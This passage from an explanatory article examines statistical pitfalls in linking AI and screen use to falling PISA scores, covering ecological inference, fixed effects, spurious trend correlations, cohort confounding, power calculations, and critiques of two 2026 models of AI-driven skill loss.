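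In the invented example, Goodman's regression fits a line to the average scores that runs from 380 points with no users to 560 if everyone is a user. A researcher would conclude that users score 180 points higher than non-users, when they score 20 points lower in every country. The line passes exactly through all three data points, so the researcher could not detect the error from the fit. The method fails because non-users in country C score 80 points more than non-users in country A, a difference the method assumes does not exist.

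The political scientist King (1997) writes in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* that Goodman himself advised against using the method where its assumption did not hold, but that people with no alternative used it anyway. Because ballots are secret, American courts that must decide whether Black and white people vote differently rely on totals from each precinct, the smallest area for which votes are counted. King gives the example of a 1994 case about the boundaries of Ohio's legislative districts, in which the plaintiffs' expert used a version of Goodman's regression and estimated that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had chosen the Democrat. Of the expert's 23 estimates, 13 were above 100%. King, who advised the state of Ohio in the case, points out that the other ten, though possible, were not necessarily right.

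King's method combines the regression with the bounds. It lets each precinct have its own rates for Black and white voters, but assumes these rates come from a common bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 100%. It also keeps each precinct's estimate within the limits set by its totals. This rules out impossible estimates and uses more of the information in the data. King tested the method on several data sets where public records showed the true answer, such as voter registration by race in the South, and reported that it worked.

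The statistician David Freedman and three colleagues disagreed. Their review, *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2012, first published in 1998), tested King's method on other data with known answers. The estimates were far from the truth, and the checks that should have warned the user were unreliable. Goodman's regression gave similar answers, and the much cruder neighbourhood model did better than either. It assumes that ethnicity makes no difference to voting within a precinct. If 100 of a precinct's 500 voters are Hispanic and a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes, the model attributes a fifth of those votes, or 18, to Hispanic voters.

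Applied to AI, the neighbourhood model would assume that users and non-users in the same country do equally well. Whether they do is the question under study, so it would be wrong to conclude that this model is the one to use. Freedman's more important objection is that the methods rest on different assumptions, and only the individual data that the researcher lacks would show which assumption is right. The successes King reports are compatible with the failures Freedman reports, because a method can work in one data set and fail in the next.

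Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, explain that King's method offers less protection than it seems to because its basic version depends on the same condition as Goodman's, that the rates do not vary systematically with the makeup of the area. They tested four methods on North Carolina's voter file, which lists the race and party registration of 5.1 million people. The actual shares of registered Democrats were 73.8% among Black voters and 19.5% among white voters, a gap of 54 percentage points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points from the totals for 2,465 precincts.

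All four methods exaggerated the gap, partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts are more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere. One method adjusted for differences between precincts in education, income, age, population density and distance from a city, which reduced the error by 6 points. Such an adjustment can remove the error completely only if precincts that are alike on the measured characteristics have the same expected rates, whatever their racial makeup. No test on totals alone can confirm that they do.

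The methods got the direction right in North Carolina, and Kuriwaki and McCartan remain confident that Black and white voters there differ greatly. But those data came from thousands of precincts in one state, with the same parties and the same form of registration. PISA has 91 participants, which differ in language, curriculum, wealth and the age at which children start school. An estimate from country averages requires something close to the assumption that non-users of AI in Japan and in Guatemala would score the same on average, which hardly anyone would accept.

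### When the group itself matters

For some questions about AI, country averages are more useful than comparisons between individuals, the reverse of the situation discussed so far. Suppose teachers stop setting essays because they can no longer tell who wrote them. Students who have never used a chatbot then get less practice too. If everyone in the class loses 20 points, the gap between users and non-users stays the same, so comparing them will show no effect. Comparing countries where teachers did and did not stop setting essays could reveal the loss.

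Groups commonly affect the outcomes of their individual members. An unvaccinated child is safer in a town where most other children are vaccinated. *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets* holds that causes ultimately act on individuals, but accepts that a group's characteristics can affect a person's outcome. A teenager may read less because friends no longer talk about books, regardless of the teenager's own screen time. Many of the broader claims about technology and skill concern similar changes in norms.

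A simple equation separates the two kinds of relationship:

score = a + βx + γx̄

Here x is 1 for a student who uses AI and 0 for one who doesn't, and x̄ is the share of users in the student's country. The coefficient β is the difference between users and non-users in the same country, and γ is how much everyone's score changes with the share of users. The average of x in a country is x̄, so the slope across country averages is β + γ. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh stated the resulting rule in 1978, that group averages give the right slope for individuals only if the group average has no separate relationship with the outcome, which here means γ is zero.

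In the invented example, β is −20 and γ is 200, and their sum is the misleading 180. Robinson treated the correlation between groups as a faulty measure of the correlation between individuals. Defenders of group-level research reply that γ may be worth studying in its own right.

*Revisiting Robinson* (Subramanian, Jones and colleagues, 2009) reanalysed Robinson's data from the 1930 census with a multilevel model, which estimates both relationships among individuals and differences between states. Illiteracy varied substantially from state to state, and the mix of Black, foreign-born and native white residents could not explain this variation. Illiteracy was much higher in states with Jim Crow laws, which segregated their schools, and this association was strongest for Black residents. After the model accounted for differences between states, the individual association between race or birthplace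 and illiteracy was considerably weaker.

The team objected to the lesson that later researchers took from Robinson's calculations, that only data on individuals count. It did not dispute the calculations themselves, according to an account from Harvard Medical School. Someone who looked only at individuals would see that Black people were more often illiterate and could miss that the law had put many of them in separate schools. Subramanian and colleagues call this the individualistic fallacy. States with Jim Crow laws also differed from others in other ways, such as wealth, so the model does not isolate the effect of the laws. It does establish that a person's state mattered in addition to the person's own race and birthplace.

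The equivalent mistake with AI would be to conclude that it has not affected learning because users and non-users score about the same. PISA helps researchers avoid this mistake because it provides both student records and country averages, which lets them estimate β and γ together. They would have hundreds of thousands of students for estimating β, but at most 91 countries and economies for estimating γ.

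A larger problem is that γ may not be an effect of AI. In the invented example, it could be 200 because widespread AI use improves teaching for everyone, or because rich countries have both good schools and many AI users. Both explanations fit the same scores, but they have different consequences for policy. Suppose β is a real effect and country A raises its share of AI users from 30% to 70%. The national average will rise by 72 points if γ is also a real effect, but fall by 8 if γ only reflects wealth.

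School phone bans illustrate this difficulty. A ban applies to everyone in a school and may change lessons even for students who never had a phone, so comparing groups is a better way to study its effects than comparing individual students. The OECD finds that countries where more students attend schools with phone bans tended to have lower science scores in 2025. Among OECD countries, the correlation is −0.33 after accounting for GDP per capita. The OECD suggests that systems with weak results were more likely to introduce bans, and few people would conclude that the bans made students worse at science. If the OECD's explanation is right, weak results might also have led some low-scoring countries to adopt more screens.

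## Can following countries over time isolate the effect of technology?

Countries with more phone bans or more computers differ from other countries in many other ways, so we learn little from comparing them in a single year. One remedy is to compare each country with its own past. Japan's language, wealth and school traditions were much the same in 2025 as in 2022, so they can't explain why its scores changed between those years.

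### What fixed effects remove

Economists usually make this comparison with a regression that has two sets of fixed effects:

score_ct = α_c + λ_t + βx_ct + ε_ct

Here c is the country and t is the year of the test. The country effect α_c is a single number for each country that captures everything about it that affects scores and stays constant. The year effect λ_t is a single number for each round that captures everything that shifts all countries' scores equally, such as a harder test. The share of students who use the technology is x_ct, β is the effect the researcher wants to estimate, and ε_ct is everything else that affects scores. With only two rounds, the country effects cancel, and the method amounts to plotting each country's change in score against its change in technology use.

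In the invented example with countries A, B and C, AI users scored 20 points below non-users in every country, but comparing national averages made it look as if they scored 180 points higher. Suppose AI use then rises by 10 percentage points in A, 15 in B and 20 in C, while something unrelated lowers all scores by 5 points. If the 20-point gap is a real effect of AI, the averages fall by 7, 8 and 9 points. Each extra 10 percentage points of use goes with an extra loss of 2 points, so the regression recovers the true figure of −20. Country C's better schools no longer distort the result, because they were just as good in the earlier round.

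The year effect also absorbs any part of the technology's effect that is the same everywhere. If AI use had risen by 20 percentage points in all three countries, AI would have lowered scores by 4 points in each, and the regression would have attributed the whole fall to the year. This is a serious limitation because OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world at once. Fixed effects can only use differences in how fast countries adopted a technology, so the analysis excludes the worldwide fall in scores that started the debate.

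### What they leave in

Anything that changes in some countries but not in others stays in ε. Suppose country C introduces a new curriculum between the two rounds, which lowers its score by 6 points. C's score falls by 15 points in total, and the regression estimates a loss of 80 points per AI user, four times the true effect.

School closures in early 2020 ranged from none in Sweden to around 20 weeks in Colombia. School principals in OECD countries reported more migrant students and refugees in 2024 than in 2018. The OECD finds that such changes do not explain the general decline in scores, but they could explain why scores fell more in some countries than in others.

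In poorer countries, the expansion of schooling is a larger problem. Since 2015, the share of 15-year-olds whom PISA covers has risen by 11 to 24 percentage points in Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Lebanon, Morocco and Paraguay. Many of the added students would previously have left school early, and they tend to score low. Paraguay's average reading score fell by 23 points per decade, but the score reached by the top quarter of all its 15-year-olds, including those out of school, held steady. Phones and internet access probably spread in Paraguay during the same years, so a researcher using a fixed-effects regression could easily blame them for a decline that was partly the result of successful school policy.

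A researcher can control for other changes that PISA measures, but there are many, and several are correlated with the changes in scores. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores tended to fall more in countries where more students reported being threatened by other students (r = −0.63). They also tended to fall more where school principals reported that profanity had become more common (r = −0.36). These correlations don't establish that bullying lowers reading scores, but they show how many things changed together in those three years.

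Controlling for all of them could also be a mistake. If phones lower scores partly by making bullying worse, a regression that holds bullying constant will leave out that part of their effect. Researchers can't tell from the data which variables are rival explanations and which are part of how phones affect scores, so they have to decide using other knowledge.

### Why two trends nearly always correlate

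Arguments such as Burn-Murdoch's compare falling test scores with rising technology use. They don't include year effects, which would remove the trend that countries share, because that trend is their evidence.

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gave the classic warning that two quantities can be strongly correlated over time without one causing the other. Between 1866 and 1911, the proportion of English marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. The correlation across the 46 years was 0.95. By the ordinary test, the odds against such a result arising by chance were many millions to one, but nobody thinks that the fall in church weddings caused the fall in deaths.

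The ordinary test fails because it assumes the 46 years are independent draws. In a slow-moving series, each year's value is mostly carried over from the year before. Yule illustrated the consequence with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. But over a short stretch, both waves are nearly straight lines, so the most common correlations are close to +1 or −1, the furthest possible from the true value of zero.

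In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, and ran a regression on each pair. A test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one about three-quarters of the time. With five unrelated explanatory series, the false alarm rate was 96%, and the average R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, was 59%. A high R² is therefore no evidence of a real relationship between two trending series.

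The OECD's average reading score has only five data points since its peak around 2012, and they show a decline. A correlation close to −1 with screen time would therefore be weak evidence that screens caused the decline, because anything else that rose over the same period, such as the number of electric cars, could correlate just as strongly.

Granger and Newbold recommended analysing changes from one period to the next as well as levels. When they did this with their random walks, false alarms fell to between 2% and 10%. They also cited a regression of British consumer spending on the money stock and other spending from 1947 to 1962, whose R² was 0.99 in levels and −0.03 in changes (it can be negative because it includes a penalty for extra variables). They did not think using changes solved every problem, and with PISA it can hide much of a true relationship, because errors in both surveys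 affect the measured change. Suppose the true rise in AI use varies between countries with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each survey measures use with an independent error whose standard deviation is 4 points. The error in the change then has a variance of 16 + 16 = 32, against 25 for the true changes, so the estimated slope shrinks to 25/(25 + 32), or 44%, of its true size.

### Neighbours are not separate experiments

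Replacing a single trend line with data from a few dozen countries doesn't fully solve the problem of too few observations, because the countries aren't independent of each other. They copy each other's school reforms, share languages and trade with the same partners, so Norway and Sweden, for example, shouldn't be counted as two independent tests of a theory.

Reading trends tend to be similar among the Nordic countries and among English-speaking countries. Scores fell by 64 points per decade in Iceland, 60 in Norway, 55 in Finland, 39 in Denmark and 36 in Sweden. They fell by 7 in the United Kingdom and the United States, 12 in Australia and New Zealand, and 18 in Ireland, though by 36 in Canada. Students in Denmark and Iceland also reported using devices for learning at school for 3.2 hours a day, the joint highest figure in the OECD data and nearly twice the OECD average. A chart of device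 use against falling scores would therefore show a cluster of Nordic countries with high use and large declines. Those five countries might be independent evidence against school laptops, or they might amount to a single observation because their scores fell for a reason they share.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated two unrelated variables for 236 nations, giving nearby nations similar values of each. When this resemblance was strong, ordinary regression falsely found a statistically significant relationship in up to 77% of the simulated data sets. When the resemblance followed shared cultural ancestry instead of distance, the rate reached 36%. Common remedies only partly reduced the false positives caused by strong spatial resemblance. Controlling for latitude left the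 rate above 50%, and adding a separate effect for each continent left it at 35%. Models that accounted for closer countries being more alike lowered it to 23% and could still detect real relationships of moderate size.

Claessens and colleagues then reanalysed 12 published correlations involving economic development or cultural values. After they controlled for the distance between countries and how closely related their languages are, six of the 12 were compatible with no association. They tested only the first, simplest regression in each study, so they do not claim to have refuted the studies. An estimate that is compatible with zero may also be imprecise. Still, half is a high proportion for findings from some of the most cited papers in the field.

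Their simulations concern levels, but the same reasoning applies to changes when neighbouring countries change together, as the Nordic countries did. Suppose 36 countries fall into six groups of six, and both adoption and the unexplained part of the score changes correlate at 0.7 within each group. By a standard approximation, the variance of the estimated slope is then 1 + 5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 3.45 times what it would be if the countries were independent, so the 36 countries provide about as much information as 10 independent ones.

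### One age, so no way to separate year from generation

Even a perfect set of countries would leave it unclear whether a change in PISA scores reflects when students took the test or when they were born. PISA always tests 15-year-olds, so the students of 2025 differ from those of 2015 in both respects. A fall in scores could reflect the conditions of 2025, which affect people of every age (a period effect), or something particular to people born around 2009, such as how they learned to read (a cohort effect).

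Suppose scores change by a points for each year of age, p for each calendar year and b for each later year of birth. Since birth year is the calendar year minus age,

a × age + p × year + b × birth year = (a − b) × age + (p + b) × year

PISA tests students of the same age each time, so its trend shows only the sum of the period and cohort effects. A fall of 2 points a year could come entirely from the period effect, entirely from the cohort effect, or from any mixture of the two, including a large loss from one partly offset by a gain from the other.

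Testing other ages cannot separate the three effects on its own. Following one generation as it grows older gives a + p, because age and calendar year advance together. Comparing people of different ages in one year gives a − b, which is the difference between the other two results and so adds nothing new. To separate the effects, a researcher needs an outside assumption, such as how much literacy normally grows after age 15.

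Skill loss from disuse should affect adults too, while failure to learn should appear mainly in the generations whose schooling changed. The OECD compared PISA 2009 students with adults born in the same years. In Norway, that generation's literacy was markedly higher around age 30, in 2023, than at 15. Over roughly the same period, the reading scores of Norwegian 15-year-olds fell sharply. If smartphones had been weakening everyone's reading, the young adults' gains would be surprising, although ordinary growth with age could have outweighed a loss. The contrast hints instead at a cause that affected later-born children or their schools.

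### Three awkward facts from PISA 2025

The most recent round contains three patterns that a theory about technology ought to explain.

**Device time and reading scores both fell between 2022 and 2025.** Students reported spending slightly less time on digital devices, both in school and outside it. The share who spent more than two hours a day on digital leisure outside school dropped by 6 percentage points. Reading scores fell by 14 points. If every hour on a device lowered scores, we would expect a small recovery instead.

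This is good evidence against an immediate effect of total hours, but much weaker evidence against an effect of particular uses. The OECD found that more students were spending over an hour a day browsing social networks, while fewer were looking up practical information or creating things, as Burn-Murdoch's explanation would predict. AI use also rose from almost nothing, and any damage may take years to build up. Each of these defences is plausible, but each replaces the original measure of exposure with another after the results are known. Anyone who blames social feeds should specify in advance which measure of feed use they expect to predict the next round's scores.

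The averages also don't show whether scores fell least in the countries that cut device time most. Checking this would be a fairer test than comparing a single pair of averages for the whole OECD.

**Increases in phone bans were not associated with better scores.** On average across OECD countries, the share of students in schools that ban phones on the premises rose from 34% in 2022 to nearly half in 2025. The correlation between the increase in a country's share and the change in its science score was 0.18 among OECD countries and 0.01 among all participants. After accounting for GDP per capita, the correlations were 0.07 and 0.03. The OECD found no association with changes in reading scores either.

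Long-standing weakness in countries with bans could help explain the negative correlation in the 2025 levels, and comparing changes avoids this problem. But countries whose results are getting worse may also be quicker to introduce bans, which would hide a benefit. The estimate is also imprecise, because with about 35 countries, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with values from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

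Bans were unlikely to change national scores much. If a ban raises scores by 5 points in the schools that adopt it, the average increase in bans would have added less than 1 point to a country's score. Bans seem to reduce leisure use at school, but students get their phones back in the afternoon. The near-zero correlations make it unlikely that phone use on school premises is the main cause of the decline, but they provide almost no evidence for or against a modest effect. Studies of individual schools before and after a ban can test for that better.

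**Advantaged students' scores fell the most.** Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among students in the top quarter of their country on PISA's index of social and economic status, and by 4 points among those in the bottom quarter. This appears to support an effect of AI, because frequent users tend to come from more advantaged homes than non-users. It fits less well with distraction by devices in class, because students in disadvantaged schools report that more often (31% against 26%).

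However, the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students narrowed by more than AI would explain. If AI users lose 20 points and use is 10 percentage points higher among advantaged students, advantaged students should lose an average of 2 points more than disadvantaged students. In reading, they lost 16 more. The gap also narrowed by 13 points in science, where the average score hardly changed, so the cause was apparently not specific to the subject that declined.

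The gap may have shrunk because students' answers about their families became less accurate. The index would then place more students from modest homes in the top quarter by mistake, narrowing the gap in every subject even if students' skills had not changed. Another possible cause is that disadvantaged students recovered from the pandemic while others did not. Either way, the decline was not concentrated among the best readers. The OECD reports that reading fell by 13 points at the 90th percentile, slightly less than the average fall. The social pattern is therefore weak evidence for or against a technology effect.

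### How many countries it would take

All these difficulties aside, would there be enough countries to see an effect? A calculation requires assumptions, and the following are illustrative rather than estimates:

- Students who take up AI lose 20 points, about a year of schooling.
- The rise in the share of users between two rounds varies across countries with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.
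- All other causes, including errors in the scores, move countries' results by a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to adoption.
- Countries are independent, and the surveys measure adoption perfectly.

A country whose adoption rises by one standard deviation more than average then loses an extra 0.10 × 20 = 2 points. Since other causes contribute 10 points of variation, the total standard deviation is √(2² + 10²) = 10.2, and the expected correlation between adoption and scores is 2/10.2, or about 0.2 (with a negative sign). To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the usual 5% level, a study needs about

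n = 3 + (2.8 / arctanh r)²

countries, where arctanh is a standard transformation that barely changes small correlations. For r = 0.2, that is about 200 countries. There are about 200 countries in the world, and only 75 education systems have science scores that can be compared between 2022 and 2025.

| Loss among users | Spread in adoption | Spread from other causes | Expected correlation (size) | Countries needed |
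|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10 percentage points | 10 points | 0.20 | about 200 |
| 20 points | 20 percentage points | 10 points | 0.37 | about 55 |
| 20 points | 10 percentage points | 20 points | 0.10 | about 790 |
| 10 points | 10 percentage points | 10 points | 0.10 | about 790 |

The second row shows that the task may be possible if countries adopt AI at very different speeds. But the third row may be closer to reality over long periods, because the decade trends in reading that the OECD lists for its 38 members have a standard deviation of about 20 points. Adding earlier rounds of PISA doesn't help isolate the effect of chatbots.

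The chance of detecting the effect in the first row is about 39% with 75 independent systems and about 22% with the OECD's 38 members. A null result would therefore be likely even if AI set every user back by a year of schooling. With 38 countries, any significant result would exaggerate the effect by at least half, because a correlation has to reach about 0.32 to be significant, which under the same assumptions corresponds to a loss of 33 points per user.

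### A high R² from twenty countries

A small sample can still produce a close statistical fit. In *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity*, Shin and Kang (2026) argue that heavy investment in AI has not raised productivity everywhere because workers also need "convergence capacity", a mix of practical understanding, awareness of what they know, long-term thinking and the ability to connect fields. Across 20 rich economies, AI adoption alone accounts for 31% of the variation in productivity growth from 2018 to 2023. Adding a score for convergence capacity, and an interaction term that lets the effect of AI depend on that score, raises the share to 86%.

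The main problem is that Shin and Kang assigned the scores, on a scale from 1 to 3, partly by judgement. South Korea scored 561 on a PISA test of problem solving, well above the 515 that their own rules require for a 3. They gave it a 1, on the grounds that the test measures ordinary human capital rather than convergence capacity. Israel's average came to 2.33, and they raised it to 3 because of its start-up culture. Productivity growth is low in Korea and high in Israel, so both decisions made the data fit their theory better. Overfitting is a lesser concern. Three random predictors would give 20 countries an R² of only about 0.16 on average, and when Shin and Kang shuffled the scores among countries 10,000 times, no shuffle matched the real result.

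Shin and Kang state that they finalised the scores before looking at the productivity data. But a well-informed person can know which economies have a reputation for innovation without seeing that data, and this knowledge can shape a judgement about a country's "integrative character".

The figures Shin and Kang publish for each country also make it possible to check what produces the R² of 0.86. The convergence score alone gives an R² of about 0.74, and adding AI adoption raises it to 0.82. The interaction, which represents their theory, contributes only the last 0.04, with a 95% interval (−0.001 to 0.057) that includes zero. Shin and Kang describe the analysis as hypothesis-generating and don't claim to have identified a cause. They also measure productivity rather than skill. They predict that people who merely approve AI output will lose their abilities, but they didn't measure anyone's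 abilities at two points in time.

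## Does a model fitted to 15 countries show that AI erodes skill?

A theory of how skill declines is easier to test than a correlation because it predicts the size and timing of the decline. Park, Kim and Han (2026), three electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, offer such a theory in *The enrichment paradox*. They built a mathematical model of how people's skill and their use of AI affect each other. They conclude that skill collapses abruptly once AI becomes good enough, and report that their model, with only three parameters, accounts for 94.6% of the variation in PISA mathematics scores across 15 countries.

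### The model

The model rests on three assumptions, which Park and colleagues call axioms. Learning requires some existing capability, learning requires practice, and people forget what they don't use. Together these give an equation for how skill changes:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and dH/dt is how fast it changes. D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to a machine. The rate of learning is α and the rate of forgetting is β.

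The first half of the equation describes learning, which is slow for beginners, because H + ε is small, and slow again near mastery, because 1 − H is small. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The factor 1 − D means people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. The second half describes forgetting, which grows with delegation and with a person's current skill.

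In most of the simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03. A person with a capability of 0.8 who delegates nothing gains about 0.008 per time step. If the same person delegates half of all tasks, learning halves and forgetting outweighs it, so capability falls by about 0.008 per step. Capability holds steady if the person delegates about a quarter of tasks.

The other equation describes how delegation changes:

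dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ is how strongly they respond to that gap. They also copy each other, and δ is the strength of this social pressure. D̄ is the average delegation in the population. The factors D and 1 − D keep delegation between 0 and 1.

The two equations form a feedback loop in which delegation lowers skill, which widens the gap between person and machine, which encourages more delegation. When K is below 1, the model has two stable states. Depending on where a society starts, its people end up either keeping all their skill and delegating nothing, or having no skill and delegating everything. Once K reaches 1, only the second state is stable.

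The name "enrichment paradox" comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both predator and prey populations. Here, better AI corresponds to the richer food supply.

### The collapse at 0.85

To find out how good AI must be to cause a collapse, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps, with some random variation, and repeated this for many values of K.

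| AI capability (K) | Human capability at the end (H) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

Capability falls fastest at a K of about 0.85. The comparable figure for a real AI model is the average of its scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, each divided by the score of human experts. This figure is 0.57 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 (April 2025), so by this measure AI passed the threshold more than three years ago.

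They then tested remedies at K = 0.9. With no policy, capability ends at 0.159. If people must do 20% of tasks without AI, or one day in a working week, it ends at 0.305, which is 92% higher. AI failures help because they too force people to practise. Capability ends at 0.127 if the AI never fails and at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, if it is unavailable a quarter of the time.

These ratios make the outcomes sound better than they are. Under the 20% rule, the simulated people's capability falls from about 0.8 to 0.305, a loss of more than 60%, although the paper's introduction says the rule preserves most of human capability. Even a rule that reserves 40% of tasks for people leaves them at 0.528.

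The figure of 0.85 also depends on where the simulated people start. They begin by delegating about 10% of tasks, and γ and δ are both 0.5, so delegation initially grows whenever K − 0.8 + 0.1 is above zero, that is, whenever K exceeds 0.7. Practice raises people's skill quickly enough to reverse this growth if K is only slightly above 0.7, but not if it is much higher. People who start with more skill can keep it at higher values of K. In the paper's supplement, a run without random variation has people start at 0.95 and delegate 2% of tasks, and they stay close to full capability at every K below 1.

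Park and colleagues varied the other settings and found thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.92. One of those settings is scope, the share of tasks that AI can do, which they put at 0.7 for current systems. They use scope to explain why calculators, which are excellent at arithmetic but do little else, have not caused a collapse. But neither published equation includes scope, so readers can't tell from them how it produces this result.

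The claim that lost skill is almost impossible to recover is weaker still. The supplement says that a society with no skill would need about 2,000 time units to get back to 0.5 after AI disappeared. That figure assumes learning stays as slow as it is at the start, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the equation exactly gives about 92 time units. With the same settings, full delegation takes 92 units to reduce capability from 0.8 to 0.05, and practice without AI takes about 82 to restore it. In the model, skill does stay low for as long as AI is available and people are free to use it, but the paper makes a different claim, that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo.

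The general idea does not depend on these equations. *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a separate model in which skill also improves with use and decays without it. In that model too, AI changes which levels of skill are stable, even when every adjustment is meant only to reduce errors on the task. Both models assume that disuse erodes skill, so their agreement is not evidence that it does, and that evidence has to come from comparing a model with data.

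### The test against PISA

Park and colleagues took mathematics scores from the seven PISA rounds between 2003 and 2022. They first fitted their model to the OECD average, which fell from 500 to 472 in their series. Seven data points were too few to determine the learning rate, so they then fitted a panel of 15 countries with 102 scores in total. They used each country's internet adoption, which ranged from 2% in Indonesia in 2003 to 97% in Sweden, as a proxy for delegation. The parameters α (estimated at 0.013), β (0.004) and H_max (787) are the same for all countries. H_max converts capability (H) into PISA points, so an average of 500 corresponds to an H of about 0.64.

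Almost all of these data predate ChatGPT. The partial exception is Ireland, which ran its 2022 test from October to December. Whatever the fit shows is therefore about the internet, not AI.

Internet adoption is also a strange measure of delegation. Taken literally, the Swedish figure means that students hand 97% of their mathematics to a machine. If true delegation is far lower, the estimate of β compensates for the error in measured exposure instead of measuring the rate of forgetting. Country averages may also be unable to determine such parameters at all.

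Each PISA round tests different students, so "forgetting" is an odd description of what happened between rounds. But the equation carries H forward from one round to the next as if it belonged to the same people. H could instead describe the school system, including its teachers, habits and expectations, and Park and colleagues do attribute the low value of β to the inertia of education systems. In that case, H would not be what was measured in the studies of individual pilots, doctors and students that they used to calibrate forgetting elsewhere.

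The paper places the PISA estimate of 0.004 at the low end of the range from those studies, 0.002 to 0.047. However, the figures are in different units. The rate of forgetting for pilots is 0.002 per month, or 0.024 per year. If the PISA fit measures time in years, as the size of the changes suggests, the rate for pilots is six times the PISA estimate, and the PISA estimate lies below the range.

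The fit also covers only half of the model, the equation for skill, because it takes delegation from the adoption data. It does not involve K, γ or δ, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for or against a collapse at 0.85. The simulations of the collapse and the policies do not use the values fitted to PISA either. Park and colleagues themselves write that current evidence supports the model's decay rates but not its thresholds, and that the value of 0.85 is a hypothesis until long-term studies test it.

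### What an R² of 0.946 measures

R² compares a model's errors with those of someone who guesses the overall average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the overall average)

If countries' scores differ greatly from the start, a model can get a high R² just by separating strong countries from weak ones. The mathematics scores below, from the OECD's *Overview of Performance Trends*, cover eight countries, including the four that Park and colleagues name in their text (Finland, Sweden, Indonesia and Türkiye).

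| Country | 2003 | 2012 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 542 | 554 | 526 | 527 |
| Finland | 544 | 519 | 507 | 484 |
| Japan | 534 | 536 | 527 | 536 |
| Sweden | 509 | 478 | 502 | 482 |
| Germany | 503 | 514 | 500 | 475 |
| Türkiye | 423 | 448 | 454 | 453 |
| Indonesia | 360 | 375 | 379 | 366 |
| Brazil | 356 | 389 | 384 | 379 |

Finland's 60-point fall is the largest change in the table between 2003 and 2022, but it is less than a third of Finland's 184-point lead over Indonesia in 2003. Across all seven rounds, 96% of the variation in these eight countries' scores is between countries. Only 4% comes from changes within countries over time, which is the part that a theory of skill loss needs to explain.

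A rule that predicts every country will always get its 2003 score contains no theory, yet it accounts for about nine-tenths of the variation in the 56 scores from these eight countries. Its squared errors add up to 20,466 and the squared deviations from the overall average add up to 227,305, so the R² is 1 − 20,466/227,305 = 0.91. The rule gets the 2003 scores right by construction, but leaving them out lowers the R² only to 0.89. Despite the high R², the rule misses Finland's 2022 score by 60 points.

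The model's R² of 0.946 is higher, though the two figures describe different sets of countries. Comparing errors in PISA points is more informative. The published fit statistics imply that the model's typical error is about 12 points. In the eight countries above, a flat line at each country's average would have a typical error of about 13. If the other countries in the panel resemble these eight, the model fits the changes in each country's scores hardly better than a flat line would.

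The model fits Finland and Sweden poorly. Under full delegation, the fitted equation allows no learning, and capability falls by 0.4% per year, the fastest decline it can produce. If Finland had delegated everything from 2003 onwards, its score would have fallen from 544 to about 504 by 2022. The actual score was 484, so the model can attribute at most two-thirds of the fall to technology. Sweden's score rose by 24 points between 2012 and 2018, whereas the equation implies a fall of about 10 at 95% adoption.

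### The comparison with simpler models

Park and colleagues also compared their model with two simpler ones, using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). This statistic rewards a close fit and charges for each parameter, because a model with enough parameters can fit anything. A lower value is better. In the form that reproduces their figures,

BIC = n ln(SSE/n) + k ln(n)

where n is the number of observations, SSE is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. With 102 observations, each parameter costs ln(102), or about 4.6.

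| Model | R² | Parameters counted | Charge for parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment paradox | 0.946 | 3 | 14 | 521 |
| Exponential decay | 0.961 | 16 | 74 | 547 |
| Separate straight line for each country | 0.981 | 30 | 139 | 541 |

The enrichment model has the worst fit of the three and ranks first only because the comparison penalizes parameters and it has so few. The exponential model has 16, a separate starting level for each of the 15 countries and one shared rate of decline. Park and colleagues say their own model doesn't need separate starting levels because H_max puts every country on a common scale.

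H_max can't explain why countries' scores differ, because it multiplies every country's capability, H, by the same number. To place Indonesia at 360 and Finland at 544 in 2003, the model has to start them at an H of 0.46 and 0.69. Those values don't follow from α, β or H_max. They don't follow from internet adoption either, since it lowers capability in the model, while countries with more internet in 2003 tended to have higher scores. The starting values must therefore come from the scores themselves.

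If so, a fair parameter count includes 15 starting values, one for each country. They add about 69 to the model's BIC, raising it from 521 to 590 and moving the model from first place to last. Counting just six of them would be enough. This count is an inference from the equation and the published statistics, since the paper does not list starting values among its parameters.

The figure of 590 may be too harsh. If the starting values are the 2003 scores, they were not chosen to give the best fit, and adjusting them would reduce the model's errors. With 18 parameters, the model would need an R² of about 0.967, up from 0.946, to beat the straight lines. It might reach that, but nobody has reported that it does.

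The exponential model also has no variable for technology. In it, scores decline at the same rate in Indonesia as in Sweden, regardless of what share of people is online. It still fits better than the model that uses internet adoption. If differences in adoption explained much of the difference between countries' trends, the model that uses adoption would probably fit better.

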